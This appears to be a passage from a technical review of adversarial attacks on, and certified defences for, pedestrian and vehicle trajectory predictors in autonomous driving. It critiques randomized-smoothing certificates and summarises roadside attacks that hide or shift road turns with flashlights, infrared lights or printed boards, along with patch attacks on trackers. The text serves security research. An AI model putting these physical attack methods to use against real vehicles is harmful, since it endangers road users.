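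Smoothing noise bends the track left in half of the copies and right in the other half. A mode that turns left in one copy must turn right in that copy's mirror image, which is equally likely. Its median path therefore goes straight on, however sharply it turns in individual runs. This argument is exact only for a lone person on a straight track, because neighbours or a turn already begun would break the symmetry. It also requires the 20-mode version and the denoiser to treat left and right alike. Still, a planner most needs separate left and right futures when the track is straight.

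Counting how often each mode changes its manoeuvre across the noisy copies would settle the matter cheaply, but Bahari and colleagues don't report this.

### Choosing the mode without the answer

A vehicle can compute all 20 sets of rectangles while driving, because the median formula needs only the observed track, but it can't determine which set has the lowest certified FDE, since that depends on where the pedestrian actually goes.

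The planner would have to account for all 20 predicted futures. A final rectangle with the average FBD of 0.64 m would cover about 0.8 m² if it were square, compared with 2 m² for the single-future model. Twenty such rectangles would cover up to 16 m² if none overlapped. The modes that Bahari and colleagues didn't select may also have larger rectangles, because choosing the mode with the lowest certified FDE favours small ones.

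That choice also makes the sampling error worse, because the best of 20 certified errors tends to come from a mode whose uncorrected bounds happen to be too narrow. A proper correction must cover all 960 bounds (48 for each mode). At 99.9% confidence per bound, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 96%, so each bound would need much higher confidence than in the single-future case.

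### Turning the list into a yes or no

TrajRS, the 2026 method from Zhang, Jin and colleagues, avoids matching altogether. It judges the predictor's output on each noisy copy as safe or unsafe and counts the verdicts, so the order of the futures doesn't matter. "Safe" means that the distance from the true future is at most a threshold $s$, and there are two versions:

- Robustness for the optimal prediction requires the closest predicted future to be within $s$ of the true one.
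- Robustness for all possible predictions requires every predicted future to be within $s$ of the true one.

These two definitions resemble the best-of-20 and strict forms of label robustness that Zhang and colleagues introduced with TrajPAC. If a car turns left and the predictor lists a left turn 0.5 m from its actual path and a right turn 10 m from it, the output is safe under the first definition and unsafe under the second.

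With only two verdicts, the certified radius for a majority vote applies directly, with the share of safe noisy outputs as $p$:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The certification of one test case runs as follows.

1. Add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observed tracks many times and run the predictor on each copy.
2. Compare each output with the recorded future and count the safe ones.
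3. Replace the observed safe share with a lower confidence limit, to allow for a lucky draw of the noise.
4. If this limit is above one half, put it into the formula for $R$. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

If 9,000 of 10,000 outputs are safe and $\sigma$ is 0.3 m, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89 and the certified radius is about 0.37 m.

The planner still needs a path, which a count of verdicts doesn't supply. TrajRS therefore groups similar noisy outputs into clusters and takes a representative path from them. Clustering is a sensible way to avoid the path through the middle of the junction, because left and right turns fall into different groups. The representative path also determines the smoothed predictor's accuracy.

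### What smoothing does to accuracy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested four pedestrian predictors, including MemoNet and MID, at several noise levels. Without smoothing, the predictors' errors were between 0.2 m and 0.3 m. MemoNet's error rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m at $\sigma = 1.0$ m, while MID's fell.

An increase to 0.59 m is small for so much noise. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s moves about half a metre between observations, and this noise displaces each observed position by 1.25 m on average. A straight line fitted to eight such positions would miss by about 2 m on average over the next 12 steps, even if the person walked straight on. The low error is therefore probably due largely to combining many noisy copies, or to selecting the closest of several futures afterwards.

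The improvement in MID needs the same caution, because it may come from extra sampling rather than from the noise. A smoothed predictor draws far more futures than the base model does in a single run, which may give the defence a better set to choose from. A fair baseline would run the unsmoothed MID the same number of times on the original track and cluster its outputs in the same way.

The noise level $\sigma$ also limits the largest radius at which any test case can be certified. A certified safety rate, the share of test cases certified at a given radius, can look poor at large radii only because $\sigma$ is small. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, no case can be certified at a radius of 1 m unless $\sigma$ is at least 0.32 m, however stable the predictor is.

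### Why so many radii are 0.73

Zhang, Jin and colleagues report a certified radius for each model across all possible predictions. The value 0.73 m appears more than once and is the largest their settings allow.

These tests use $\sigma = 0.3$ m and 1,000 samples. Suppose that all 1,000 outputs are safe. The true safe share could still be slightly below 100%, and a two-sided 99.9% confidence interval puts its lower limit at $0.0005^{1/1000} = 0.9924$. The radius is then

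$$0.3\times\Phi^{-1}(0.9924)=0.3\times 2.43=0.73\text{ m}.$$

A single unsafe output would reduce it to 0.70 m. More samples would raise the ceiling, but only slowly.

| Samples, all of them safe | Largest radius at σ = 0.3 m | Largest radius at σ = 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 m | 1.45 m |
| 1,000 | 0.73 m | 2.43 m |
| 10,000 | 0.95 m | 3.17 m |
| 100,000 | 1.14 m | 3.79 m |

Two models with a radius of 0.73 m may not be equally robust. One might fail on one noisy copy in 2,000 and the other on one in a billion, yet a test with 1,000 samples would often show no failure in either. Telling them apart would require more samples, more noise or a stricter threshold.

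Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that certifying all possible predictions works best at higher thresholds, and that lower, stricter ones may need more samples because the predictions are multi-modal. More samples help when the safe share is high but uncertain, but they can't help when the predictor correctly lists both a left and a right turn, since at most one of these can be close to the truth. If two futures are more than $2s$ apart, the list fails whichever of them happens, even without an attack.

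At a threshold of 2 m, this definition can therefore certify only outputs whose futures are all within 4 m of one another. It favours predictors that leave out alternatives, which is a poor incentive at a junction. If a predictor samples its futures, a count also cannot establish a claim about "all possible predictions", because the test covers only the futures drawn.

### One radius for each person or one for the whole scene?

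The TrajRS definition allows each road user's track to change by up to the radius, but the theorem applies that limit to the combined change across all tracks. The two agree only when a single track changes.

If the tracks of $M$ people all change equally, the guarantee therefore covers a change of only $R/\sqrt{M}$ per person. With $R = 0.73$ m, that is 0.37 m for a pedestrian and three neighbours, and 0.16 m for a pedestrian and 20 neighbours. If an attacker shifts every position in the larger scene equally, the guarantee covers less than 6 cm per position.

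The corrected guarantee is still large by the standards of this literature. TrajPAC's main experiments let every coordinate move by up to 3 cm, and an L2 ball needs a radius of 0.24 m to contain all such changes for four people, or 0.55 m for 21. A TrajRS radius of 0.73 m covers both cases, including the corners of the box, which TrajPAC can reach only by extrapolation. The two results aren't directly comparable, because TrajPAC examines the unmodified predictor at half the threshold.

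### Half of the noisy outputs

The certificate guarantees a minimum share of noisy copies that give a safe output. At the edge of the certified radius, that share may be as low as one half. The formula also gives the guaranteed share for smaller attacks, here for $\sigma = 0.3$ m and a certified radius of 0.73 m.

| Size of the attack (m) | Guaranteed share of safe outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
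| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.73 | 50% |

For a classifier, a bare majority is enough, because the smoothed classifier returns the majority's class. A trajectory predictor has to return a path, not the label "safe", and even if most of its outputs are safe, the path it chooses may not be one of them.

Suppose 60% of the noisy outputs under attack are safe and fall into three clusters of 20% each, one for each walking speed. The other 40% form a single cluster predicting that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, when she actually crosses the road. If the representative comes from the largest cluster, the planner receives the unsafe path even though the certificate is valid. Other clustering rules would fail in other cases, unless somebody proves a bound for the rule itself.

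The definition for the optimal prediction also has the same weakness as best-of-k error, because every noisy copy could count as safe even if nearly every predicted future is wrong.

### A certificate that needs the answer

TrajRS counts the safe outputs by comparing them with the true future, which is available in a recorded dataset. A vehicle on the road can't compute $p$ or $R$ for the scene in front of it because that future hasn't happened yet. Somebody choosing between models could use the certificate to evaluate them on test cases before deployment, but the planner can't use it to tell whether a particular prediction is fragile while driving.

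Cohen and colleagues' method can certify that a smoothed image classifier's prediction won't change, even when nobody knows whether that prediction is correct. Researchers need the true label only afterwards, to count how many certified predictions were right. In TrajRS, by contrast, the true future is part of the certified property. Zhang and colleagues recognised that TrajPAC's label robustness also depends on the true future, and introduced pure robustness partly for cases where that future is unknown.

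The threshold also matters when predictions are compared with the true path. The main experiments use 2 m, while the unsmoothed predictors' errors are 0.2 m to 0.3 m, so the error in a certified case may be seven to ten times that of an ordinary prediction. If the error is ADE, as in TrajPAC, a prediction for a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s can head 30 degrees away from the true direction and still pass. Its average error is about 1.75 m, but it ends more than 3 m from the right place, which could put the pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road. A prediction that a pedestrian will stand still also passes if she is walking slower than about 0.75 m/s.

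A threshold of 0.5 m would be much more informative about safety, at least for the optimal prediction. It would probably also reduce the certified radii, and it would be useful to know by how much.

### Certifying the whole set

The returned output can be certified without reference to the true future. Centre smoothing returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, under any chosen distance. Suppose a ball of radius $D$ around the returned output contains more than 69% of the noisy outputs. With $R/\sigma = 0.5$, it will still contain more than half of them under any permitted attack. The smallest ball containing at least half of the noisy outputs for the attacked track therefore has a radius of at most $D$. This ball must overlap the original one, because one contains at least half of the attacked track's noisy outputs and the other contains more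 than half. The returned output therefore can't move by more than $2D$.

For a multi-modal predictor, each output could be the whole set of futures. The distance between two sets would be the largest gap between any future in either set and the nearest future in the other. This distance ignores order, so no modes would need matching, and it would increase if an attack removed the left turn or added a new one. A small $2D$ would guarantee that every original future still has a close counterpart in the attacked set, and the vehicle could compute $2D$ while driving.

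Neither Bahari and colleagues nor TrajRS provides this guarantee. Its usefulness would depend on how consistent the sets are across the noisy copies. If a rare left turn appears in only half of them, $D$ is at least half the distance from that turn to the nearest other future, and the certificate is weak. The certificate would also not cover the probabilities of the futures unless the distance between sets included them.

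## Does smoothing protect vehicle predictors against realistic attacks?

The smoothing certificates described so far all concern pedestrians. For vehicles, the main evidence comes from a study that Schumann and colleagues released in March 2026. They measured how much smoothing lowers the error under attack but computed no certificate. Bahari and colleagues had posted their work on smoothing for pedestrian prediction two years earlier, although Schumann and colleagues believed that nobody had yet applied smoothing to trajectory prediction. The 2026 study appears to be the first to test smoothed vehicle predictors against attacks that a real car could carry out.

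The smoothed predictor returns the mean of the base model's outputs on 20 noisy copies of the track. Twenty copies could support only a weak guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the largest of 20 outputs lies above the 71st percentile, so even a bound on the median that runs from the smallest output to the largest would hold only up to a radius of $0.55\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ m, that is 0.14 m over the whole track, or 4 cm for each of 12 positions, while the weakest attack in the study is allowed to move a position by 25 cm.

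### Noise on positions and noise on controls

The simplest method adds independent noise to every past position, which makes a smooth track jagged. When Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) introduced the attack used here, their tracks had 12 positions 0.1 seconds apart. At that spacing, noise of 0.25 m typically changes the acceleration implied by three successive positions by about 61 m/s², or six times gravity. Ordinary training data contains no such driving, so the predictor may do badly on the noisy copies even without an attack.

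The defence can instead produce each noisy copy by adding noise to the car's controls, the acceleration $a$ and path curvature $\kappa$ that the attack also alters. In each time step $\Delta t$ of the attack's vehicle model, the speed $v$ changes by $a\,\Delta t$, the heading changes by $v\kappa\,\Delta t$, and the car moves forward along its new heading.

1. Recover the controls at each step from the recorded positions.
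2. Add random noise to the controls.
3. Start from the original first position and speed, and drive the model forward with the noisy controls.
4. Give the resulting track to the predictor.

In this model, a car's position follows from its speed and heading, so it can't jump sideways. Its heading changes in proportion to its speed, so a stationary car can't turn. Position noise would make a stationary car appear to move at random.

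Schumann and colleagues scale the control noise so that the shift it builds up in the car's position roughly matches $\sigma$. For the acceleration, they use a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt3\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2}.$$

The cube of $H$ appears because a change in acceleration $j$ steps before the end shifts the last position by about $j\,\Delta t^2$ times the change, and the squares of the numbers from 1 to $H$ add up to about $H^3/3$. With 12 positions and $\sigma = 0.25$ m, $\sigma_a$ is only about 1 m/s². With $\sigma = 1$ m it is 4.2 m/s², so the noisy car would switch between hard braking and hard acceleration within a fraction of a second, and its tracks would no longer look much like driving.

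The two kinds of noise match only roughly. Control noise leaves the first position unchanged and shifts only the last one by about $\sigma$, so it displaces the track less overall. Schumann and colleagues caution that equal values of $\sigma$ may not be comparable.

### Results on two datasets

The experiments tested Trajectron++ and ADAPT, which outputs a limited set of futures instead of samples. They used left turns from L-GAP and scenes from rounD in which the attacker enters a roundabout in front of the self-driving vehicle. Because L-GAP is small, the models for it were also trained on nuScenes. The attack is designed to raise average displacement error (ADE) while changing positions by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m, and the noise levels have the same three values.

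On rounD, Schumann and colleagues also trained versions of both predictors on noisy tracks. They drew new noise once per track in each epoch, so training takes about as much computation as training without noise. The table gives ADE in metres for noise of 0.25 m.

| Predictor and data | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 0.5 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
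| Trajectron++, rounD | Position noise | 0.341 | 1.405 | 1.610 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Position noise, also in training | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.251 | 1.724 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control noise | 0.533 | 2.822 | 3.025 | 4.880 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control noise, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 1.104 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Position noise | 0.471 | 0.637 | 0.833 | 2.020 |
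| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Control noise | 0.637 | 0.749 | 0.762 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Position noise | 1.420 | 1.617 | 1.958 | 2.723 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Control noise | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.558 | 1.428 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Position noise | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.563 | 1.644 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Position noise, also in training | 1.174 | 1.185 | 1.173 | 1.206 |
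| ADAPT, rounD | Control noise | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.552 | 0.569 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Control noise, also in training | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.685 |

Trajectron++ gains most on rounD. Under the 0.25 m attack, position noise cuts its error by 72% without retraining, and adding control noise during both training and use cuts it by 90%. On L-GAP, position noise improves the same predictor by only 1% to 4%. ADAPT has the best trade-off on L-GAP, where control noise halves its error under the 1 m attack and leaves its clean error almost unchanged.

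ADAPT does better with control noise, as expected from the argument about drivable tracks. Trajectron++ without retraining mostly does better with position noise. This may be because jitter that cancels out from one position to the next has less effect on its predictions, while control noise resembles a real change of speed or direction and shifts them accordingly.

Training on control noise greatly improves Trajectron++ on rounD but makes ADAPT worse. The study gives no results for the noise-trained predictors without averaging, so the 90% reduction may come largely from training on more varied tracks. If it does, the vehicle could run the predictor once per prediction instead of 20 times.

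Small differences in these tables also need caution. In *STEP*, a platform for testing trajectory predictors, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained each of four predictors nine times on different parts of Argoverse 2. The results varied enough to change which of two predictors performed better. The smoothing study gives one value per setting, so its 1% to 4% gain on L-GAP might disappear if Trajectron++ were retrained.

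### When smoothing makes things worse

The study covers 36 combinations of predictor, dataset and smoothing method, each under three attacks. In 52 of these 108 cases, the smoothed predictor has a higher error than the undefended one.

Smoothing sometimes makes errors much larger. Without retraining, control noise of 1 m raises Trajectron++'s error on rounD under the 0.25 m attack from 4.989 m to 10.604 m. Position noise of 1 m raises ADAPT's clean error on L-GAP from 1.169 m to 6.576 m, more than twice the error that the strongest attack causes in the undefended model. Even the smallest position noise, which helps Trajectron++ on both datasets, more than doubles ADAPT's error under attack on rounD.

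The designer therefore has to choose the noise separately for each predictor. Schumann and colleagues point out that position noise of 0.25 m for Trajectron++ and control noise of 0.25 m for ADAPT lower every error under attack on both datasets, without retraining. However, they picked these settings from the same test results. Testing on a third dataset would show whether the settings work on other data.

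They conclude that smoothing causes "at most a marginal reduction" in accuracy on unattacked (clean) data. That holds for the best setting in three of the four pairings of predictor and dataset. For Trajectron++ on rounD, the clean error roughly triples, from 0.116 m to 0.341 m with position noise and 0.376 m with control noise in training too. The lowest clean error among the 12 smoothed versions is 0.300 m. They mention this exception in the discussion but not in the conclusion or abstract. Across the study, 33 of the 36 combinations raise the clean error, and 31 raise it by more than 10%.

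An extra 26 cm of error when there is no attack may be worth accepting if smoothing removes 4.5 m of error under attack. But with those figures, smoothing lowers the average error only if attackers alter more than about 5% of tracks.

### How demanding was the attack?

Schumann and colleagues describe the attack in terms of the base model's predictions. They don't state whether the search included the noise and averaging used for smoothing, so it is unclear whether the attack targeted the smoothed predictor.

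The reported errors suggest that the attack did not find the worst case for the smoothed model. A 1 m limit permits every change that a 0.25 m limit permits, so the worst-case error can't fall as the limit grows. Yet smoothed ADAPT's error on L-GAP is 1.509 m at the smallest limit and 1.428 m at the largest. (The paper's text gives the fall as 0.81 m, but the values in its table differ by 0.081 m.) Schumann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that smoothing makes the size of the attack matter less, but an attack aimed at the wrong model would produce the same pattern.

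In 15 of the 108 cases, the error under attack is lower than the clean error. Most of these differences are a few millimetres and could be random, but the largest is 0.86 m. In that case, ADAPT's error with 1 m position noise falls from 6.576 m on clean L-GAP tracks to 5.716 m under the 1 m attack. The search starts from the unaltered track, so an effective attack on the smoothed model should not end with a lower error than it started with.

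The STEP experiments are consistent with this. Schumann and colleagues altered tracks to attack one predictor, then tested other predictors on the same tracks. When they directly attacked an ADAPT model trained on rounD, its error rose with the limit, from 1.735 m to 1.821 m, 1.991 m and 2.319 m. Its error fell below the clean value only on tracks altered to attack other predictors.

This evidence is circumstantial, since a search disrupted by random noise could also fail against the smoothed model. The source code linked in the smoothing study should resolve this. Until someone checks it, the errors under attack are best read as lower limits on the error an informed attacker could cause. They are evidence of protection against an attacker who has the base model and ignores the smoothing. An adaptive attack might substantially raise ADAPT's 1.428 m error and might also change which kind of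 noise works best.

The large gain on rounD may also have a cause other than protection against attacks. In the STEP experiments, the error of another predictor, AutoBot, jumped from 1.646 m to about 14.5 m at all three limits, whichever of three predictors the attack targeted. Schumann and colleagues see this as a sign that attacks transfer easily between models, but an error that hardly depends on the attack's size or target could also come from something that all the altered tracks share. They note that the attack procedure smooths the tracks to keep acceleration and curvature reasonable. Trajectron++ shows a similar jump, from 0.116 m to 4.989 m at the smallest limit. If the processing causes much of this jump, randomized smoothing may mainly have made Trajectron++ less sensitive to the processing. Running the rounD tracks through the procedure without an attack would test this.

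The attack was also designed only to raise ADE. Smoothing is unlikely to help against the 2025 collision attack, which relies on the predictions staying almost the same. It might even make that attack easier, because smoothed predictions change less when the track changes slightly.

### What the averaging does to separate futures

As written, the study's formula averages the first predicted future from each of the 20 runs, then the second from each, and so on. Trajectron++ samples its futures in no fixed order, so this averages different manoeuvres together.

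Suppose a car waiting at a roundabout moves 10 m ahead in half of the sampled futures and stays still in the other half. The average of 20 such endpoints is 5 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 1.1 m. Almost every smoothed future would then show the car stopping partway into the roundabout, which no individual run predicted. This may affect ADAPT less if its futures keep the same order and meaning across noisy copies.

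The reported errors might not reveal the merging. The smoothing study doesn't state how many futures it scores or how it combines their errors. In the 2025 attack paper, Schumann and colleagues define ADE as the mean error over all 100 predicted futures, while the STEP results use the best of six. The smoothing study takes its attack from the 2025 paper, so it probably uses the mean too.

If the car in the example does enter the roundabout, the mean final error is about 5 m both before and after smoothing. The best-of-100 error would rise from zero to about 2 m. A mean over all futures can even reward merging, because the average of several paths is never farther from the truth than the paths are on average:

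$$\Big\lVert \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i-Y\Big\rVert\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat Y_i-Y\rVert.$$

If a predictor's predictions scatter under attack, averaging 20 runs would reduce its error even without added noise. For example, if one run predicts a path 4 m to the left of the true one and another predicts one 4 m to the right, each has an error of 4 m, but their average has none. The study doesn't include a baseline that averages runs without noise. On clean L-GAP tracks, Trajectron++'s error hardly changes with the smallest position noise, so averaging probably has little effect there, but predictions may scatter more under attack.

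If the study did use the mean, the lower errors are not evidence that the planner still receives separate futures for entering and waiting. If it used a best-of-k error instead, the gains are more impressive, because smoothing achieved them despite any merging of these futures.

The defence could avoid the problem by keeping all the futures from the 20 runs instead of averaging them. The planner would then receive the share of futures in which the car enters the roundabout. That share is a vote over noisy copies of the input, like the count of safe outputs that Zhang and colleagues use in TrajRS, so Cohen and colleagues' formula would give a limit on how far an attacker could change it. With enough samples, the vehicle could compute this limit while driving, because the calculation does not require the true future.

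## Do these defences fit the threats and driving systems found on the road?

In the smoothing study on vehicles, the attacker may move each past position by up to 1 m. The pedestrian certificates instead limit the total change to the track. To compare the two, suppose an attacker moves each of $H$ positions by a distance $d$. The L2 size of the change is $d\sqrt{H}$, so moving nine positions by 0.25 m gives 0.75 m. That is 7.5 times the radius of 0.1 m that Bahari and colleagues certify. In the other direction, a radius $R$ shared equally among the $H$ positions of $M$ tracks leaves each position with

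$$d=\frac{R}{\sqrt{MH}}.$$

### Certified radii and attack sizes on one scale

The table applies this formula to the pedestrian certificates. The first row has nine past positions and the others have eight.

| Certificate | Radius (m) | Shift per position, one track | Shift per position, four tracks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues, EqMotion | 0.10 | 3.3 cm | 1.7 cm | Path stays in rectangles with an average FBD of 0.99 m (1.21 m if all tracks may change) |
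| TrajRS, MID and Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 26 cm | 13 cm | All predictions within 2 m |
| TrajRS, AgentFormer | 0.25 | 9 cm | 4 cm | All predictions within 3 m |
| TrajRS, AgentFormer | 0.70 | 25 cm | 12 cm | All predictions within 5 m |
| TrajRS, MemoNet | 0.56 | 20 cm | 10 cm | All predictions within 5 m |
| TrajRS, largest possible at σ = 1.0 m | 3.17 | 112 cm | 56 cm | Best of 20 predictions within 2 m |

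The TrajRS guarantees apply to at least half of the noisy outputs. The four middle rows all come from one pedestrian in the ETH/UCY hotel scene.

A radius of 0.73 m just covers an attack that moves all eight positions of one track by 0.25 m, because that attack has an L2 size of 0.71 m. Moving them by 0.5 m or 1 m requires a radius of 1.41 m or 2.83 m, and only the highest noise level in the TrajRS experiments can reach 2.83 m.

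Larger radii usually come with weaker guarantees. Zhang and colleagues could not certify AgentFormer or MemoNet at all with a threshold of 2 m. AgentFormer's radius reached 0.70 m only when they raised the threshold to 5 m. At that threshold, a prediction that a pedestrian will stand still would count as safe even if she walks straight on at 1.3 m/s, because its average error is 3.4 m.

A larger radius $R$ would widen EqMotion's rectangles. If the noisy outputs are normally distributed, the width of the median bound is proportional to $R$, so raising $R$ from 0.1 m to 0.75 m at the same noise level would increase the average FBD from 0.99 m to about 7.4 m. At $\sigma = 0.2$ m, the bound for the larger radius would also depend on a percentile that only about one noisy output in 11,000 exceeds, and 100 copies are too few to estimate it.

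Attacks don't always use the full perturbation limit. In the L-GAP experiment with past and future controls, the attack moved the past track by no more than 0.15 m on average, although the limit was 0.9 m. If each of 12 positions shifts by 0.15 m, the total perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.52 m. A certificate with a radius between 0.5 m and 0.75 m could therefore be useful against some drivable attacks, if it gave a tight guarantee for a vehicle predictor.

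The L2 size also depends on how often the system records a position. The same 0.25 m sideways shift of a five-second track has a size of 0.79 m at two positions per second, but 1.77 m at the ten per second of Argoverse 2. A predictor may tolerate more noise when it has more positions to average over, which would offset some of this difference. Even so, a radius from a pedestrian dataset is of little use for assessing vehicle predictions until somebody converts it.

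### When the map is wrong

All these radii apply to changes in tracks. Many vehicle predictors also use a map, and smoothing only the tracks gives every noisy copy the same map. If the map is wrong, the predictor may produce the same wrong path for every copy. The bound around that path would then be narrow and still valid for changes to the track.

*Uncertainty Matters* (2026) notes that predictors typically treat the map as certain. If sensor noise makes the mapping software show a sharp turn where the lane is straight, the predictor may confidently forecast that a car will follow the false turn.

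An attacker can cause such errors from the roadside. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that build a map from a vehicle's cameras as it drives. These models tend to draw the two sides of a road alike. At a fork, where one boundary turns away and the other runs straight, they may draw both straight. Even without an attack, MapTR did this in 31 of 100 asymmetric scenes (the paper's text says 35) and VectorMapNet in 60.

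Lou and colleagues used either a bright flashlight on a tripod or a printed board one metre square to hide the start of a turn. One attack makes the turn disappear from the map, so the vehicle can't plan a route through it. The other moves the turn closer, so the planned path may cross the real edge of the road.

They also tested both attacks with a real vehicle in eight scenes. The flashlight removed the turn in all eight, and the board removed it in seven. Without interference, the model missed the turn in one scene. Moving the turn closer was harder, and worked in three scenes with the flashlight and two with the board. They used one moment from each scene and note that the effect weakens once the vehicle has passed the light.

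Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *TwinIR* that hiding one boundary with a single light sometimes fails because the model may reconstruct the turn from another boundary that is still visible. Their attack therefore uses up to two near-infrared lights, which people can barely see. The table gives their results on 100 asymmetric nuScenes scenes with simulated glare.

| Map model | Unreachable goals: no attack / one flashlight / infrared | Unsafe planned paths: no attack / one flashlight / infrared |
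|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26% / 40% / 51% | 13% / 26% / 32% |
| MapTR | 27% / 44% / 55% | 10% / 27% / 30% |
| DAMap | 26% / 41% / 53% | 14% / 25% / 33% |

In the earlier paper, attacks raise the rate of unsafe paths by 17 percentage points to 27%, but the abstract describes this as an increase of "up to 27%".

These rates describe the self-driving vehicle's own route, so any effect on predictions for other road users is inferred. The infrared attack also needs cameras that respond to infrared, and Hu and colleagues' test vehicle had no infrared-blocking filters. Such filters would probably weaken the attack considerably, but they wouldn't stop one that used an ordinary flashlight.

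### Defences against map errors

Only about a fifth of the nuScenes scenes are asymmetric, so Lou and colleagues tried to counter the bias by training MapTR for ten more epochs on 2,471 asymmetric frames. This defence lowered the rate of unreachable goals under attack by up to 11% and the rate of unsafe paths by up to 3%. If these are percentage points, as in the rest of the paper, the defence removed at most 3 of the 17 points that the flashlight added to the rate of unsafe paths.

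Adding LiDAR, a laser sensor that the flashlight does not affect, may help more than Lou and colleagues suggest. They conclude that extra sensors alone are not a defence, because up to 27% of goals were still unreachable for GeMap, another map model, when it used both cameras and LiDAR. But 27% of goals were also unreachable for MapTR without an attack. The 18% rate of unsafe paths is better evidence that some danger remained.

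An attacker with digital access could alter the predictor's map data. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes attacks that make small changes to the encoded map, and reports that training on such attacks improves robustness to them. This is adversarial training applied to maps rather than tracks, so its protection is also empirical.

Other researchers give the predictor an estimate of how reliable each part of the map is. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) extended three map models to output this uncertainty and passed it to two vehicle predictors, HiVT and DenseTNT. In one scene, HiVT's predictions stayed in the correct lane with the uncertainty estimates but ran into the road boundary without them. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that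 the method brought gains of up to 15% in accuracy and 50% in training speed, though the original paper's conclusion swaps the two figures.

*Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that the benefit of including map uncertainty depends on how the vehicle is moving, and uses a forecast of that motion to decide how to include it. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) makes separate estimates of the uncertainty in where something on the map is and in what it is.

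This should help with ordinary mapping errors, where the model has some sign that its view is poor, but it may help much less against the roadside attacks. Lou and colleagues estimated MapTR's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. The average uncertainty was 0.178 when the model wrongly drew an asymmetric road as symmetric, and 0.464 when it drew an asymmetric road. The model was therefore more confident when it made the mistake that the attacker wants. The newer methods estimate uncertainty differently, so they might do better, but they would need to be tested against this attack.

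### Missing, invented and swapped tracks

Before a predictor can use a track, a tracker must decide which detections in successive frames belong to the same road user. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes two ways to disrupt this matching. Tracker hijacking suppresses the real detection and creates false ones beside it, so the track moves in the wrong direction. In one such attack, a printed patch shifts an object's detected box against its true direction of travel. The tracker eventually loses the object and gives it a new identity some frames later. Identity switching makes the tracker assign one object's identity to another.

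A tracking swap can be larger than any certified change. Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side, 2 m apart, and the tracker exchanges their past tracks. Every past position then changes by 2 m. Over eight positions, the total change has an L2 size of 5.7 m for each person and 8 m for both together, while the largest possible TrajRS radius is 3.17 m. If the pedestrians are walking in opposite directions, most positions change by more than 2 m.

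A norm ball doesn't cover missing or invented road users. When the detector misses a pedestrian, a defence has no track to add noise to and no prediction to certify. An invented pedestrian adds coordinates that the original scene didn't contain, so the distance between the two inputs has no obvious definition. A milder version of the problem occurs when the tracker gives a road user a new identity, which leaves the predictor with only the few positions recorded since the change.

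Traffic signals and types of road user are categories, so they can't change by a few centimetres either. If a predictor takes the type as an input, a defence could run the smoothed predictor once for a pedestrian and once for a cyclist, and give the planner both sets of rectangles. That would protect against one being mislabelled as the other, but the planner would have to keep the car out of both areas, and the cyclist's rectangles would lie much further ahead.

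Even an ordinary change to one track can affect the predictions for other road users. In the AdvDO experiments, Cao and colleagues found that AgentFormer's average error for road users the attacker did not control was 2.03 m, compared with an overall clean error of 1.83 m if they used the version with a map. This effect is much smaller than the effect on the attacker's own predicted path, but a certificate that only allows changes to the predicted pedestrian's own track does not cover it. That is a good reason to prefer the wider rectangles that allow changes to every track.

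### Newer predictors and end-to-end driving

The smoothing theorem also applies to newer vehicle predictors, but the published radii and error reductions may not, because these results depend on how noise affects each model. The defence experiments on vehicles mostly use older models, such as Trajectron++ (2020), AgentFormer (2021) and ADAPT (2023). Even among these, control noise affects Trajectron++ and ADAPT quite differently.

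Knowing which design features make a predictor vulnerable would help. Cao and colleagues found that the AdvDO attack changed the attacking car's predicted path more with AgentFormer than with Trajectron++. They suggest this may be because AgentFormer lets one road user's past directly influence another's future. Many newer predictors also use transformers, so they could be similarly vulnerable.

However, other results in the same study show the attack harming Trajectron++ more than AgentFormer. With a map, the attack raised final displacement error from 4.10 m to 8.56 m for Trajectron++ and from 3.81 m to 5.75 m for AgentFormer. The miss rate also rose more for Trajectron++, from 35% to 57%, than for AgentFormer, from 28% to 44%. The ranking depends on the measure, so these two models are a poor basis for predicting how a current transformer will behave.

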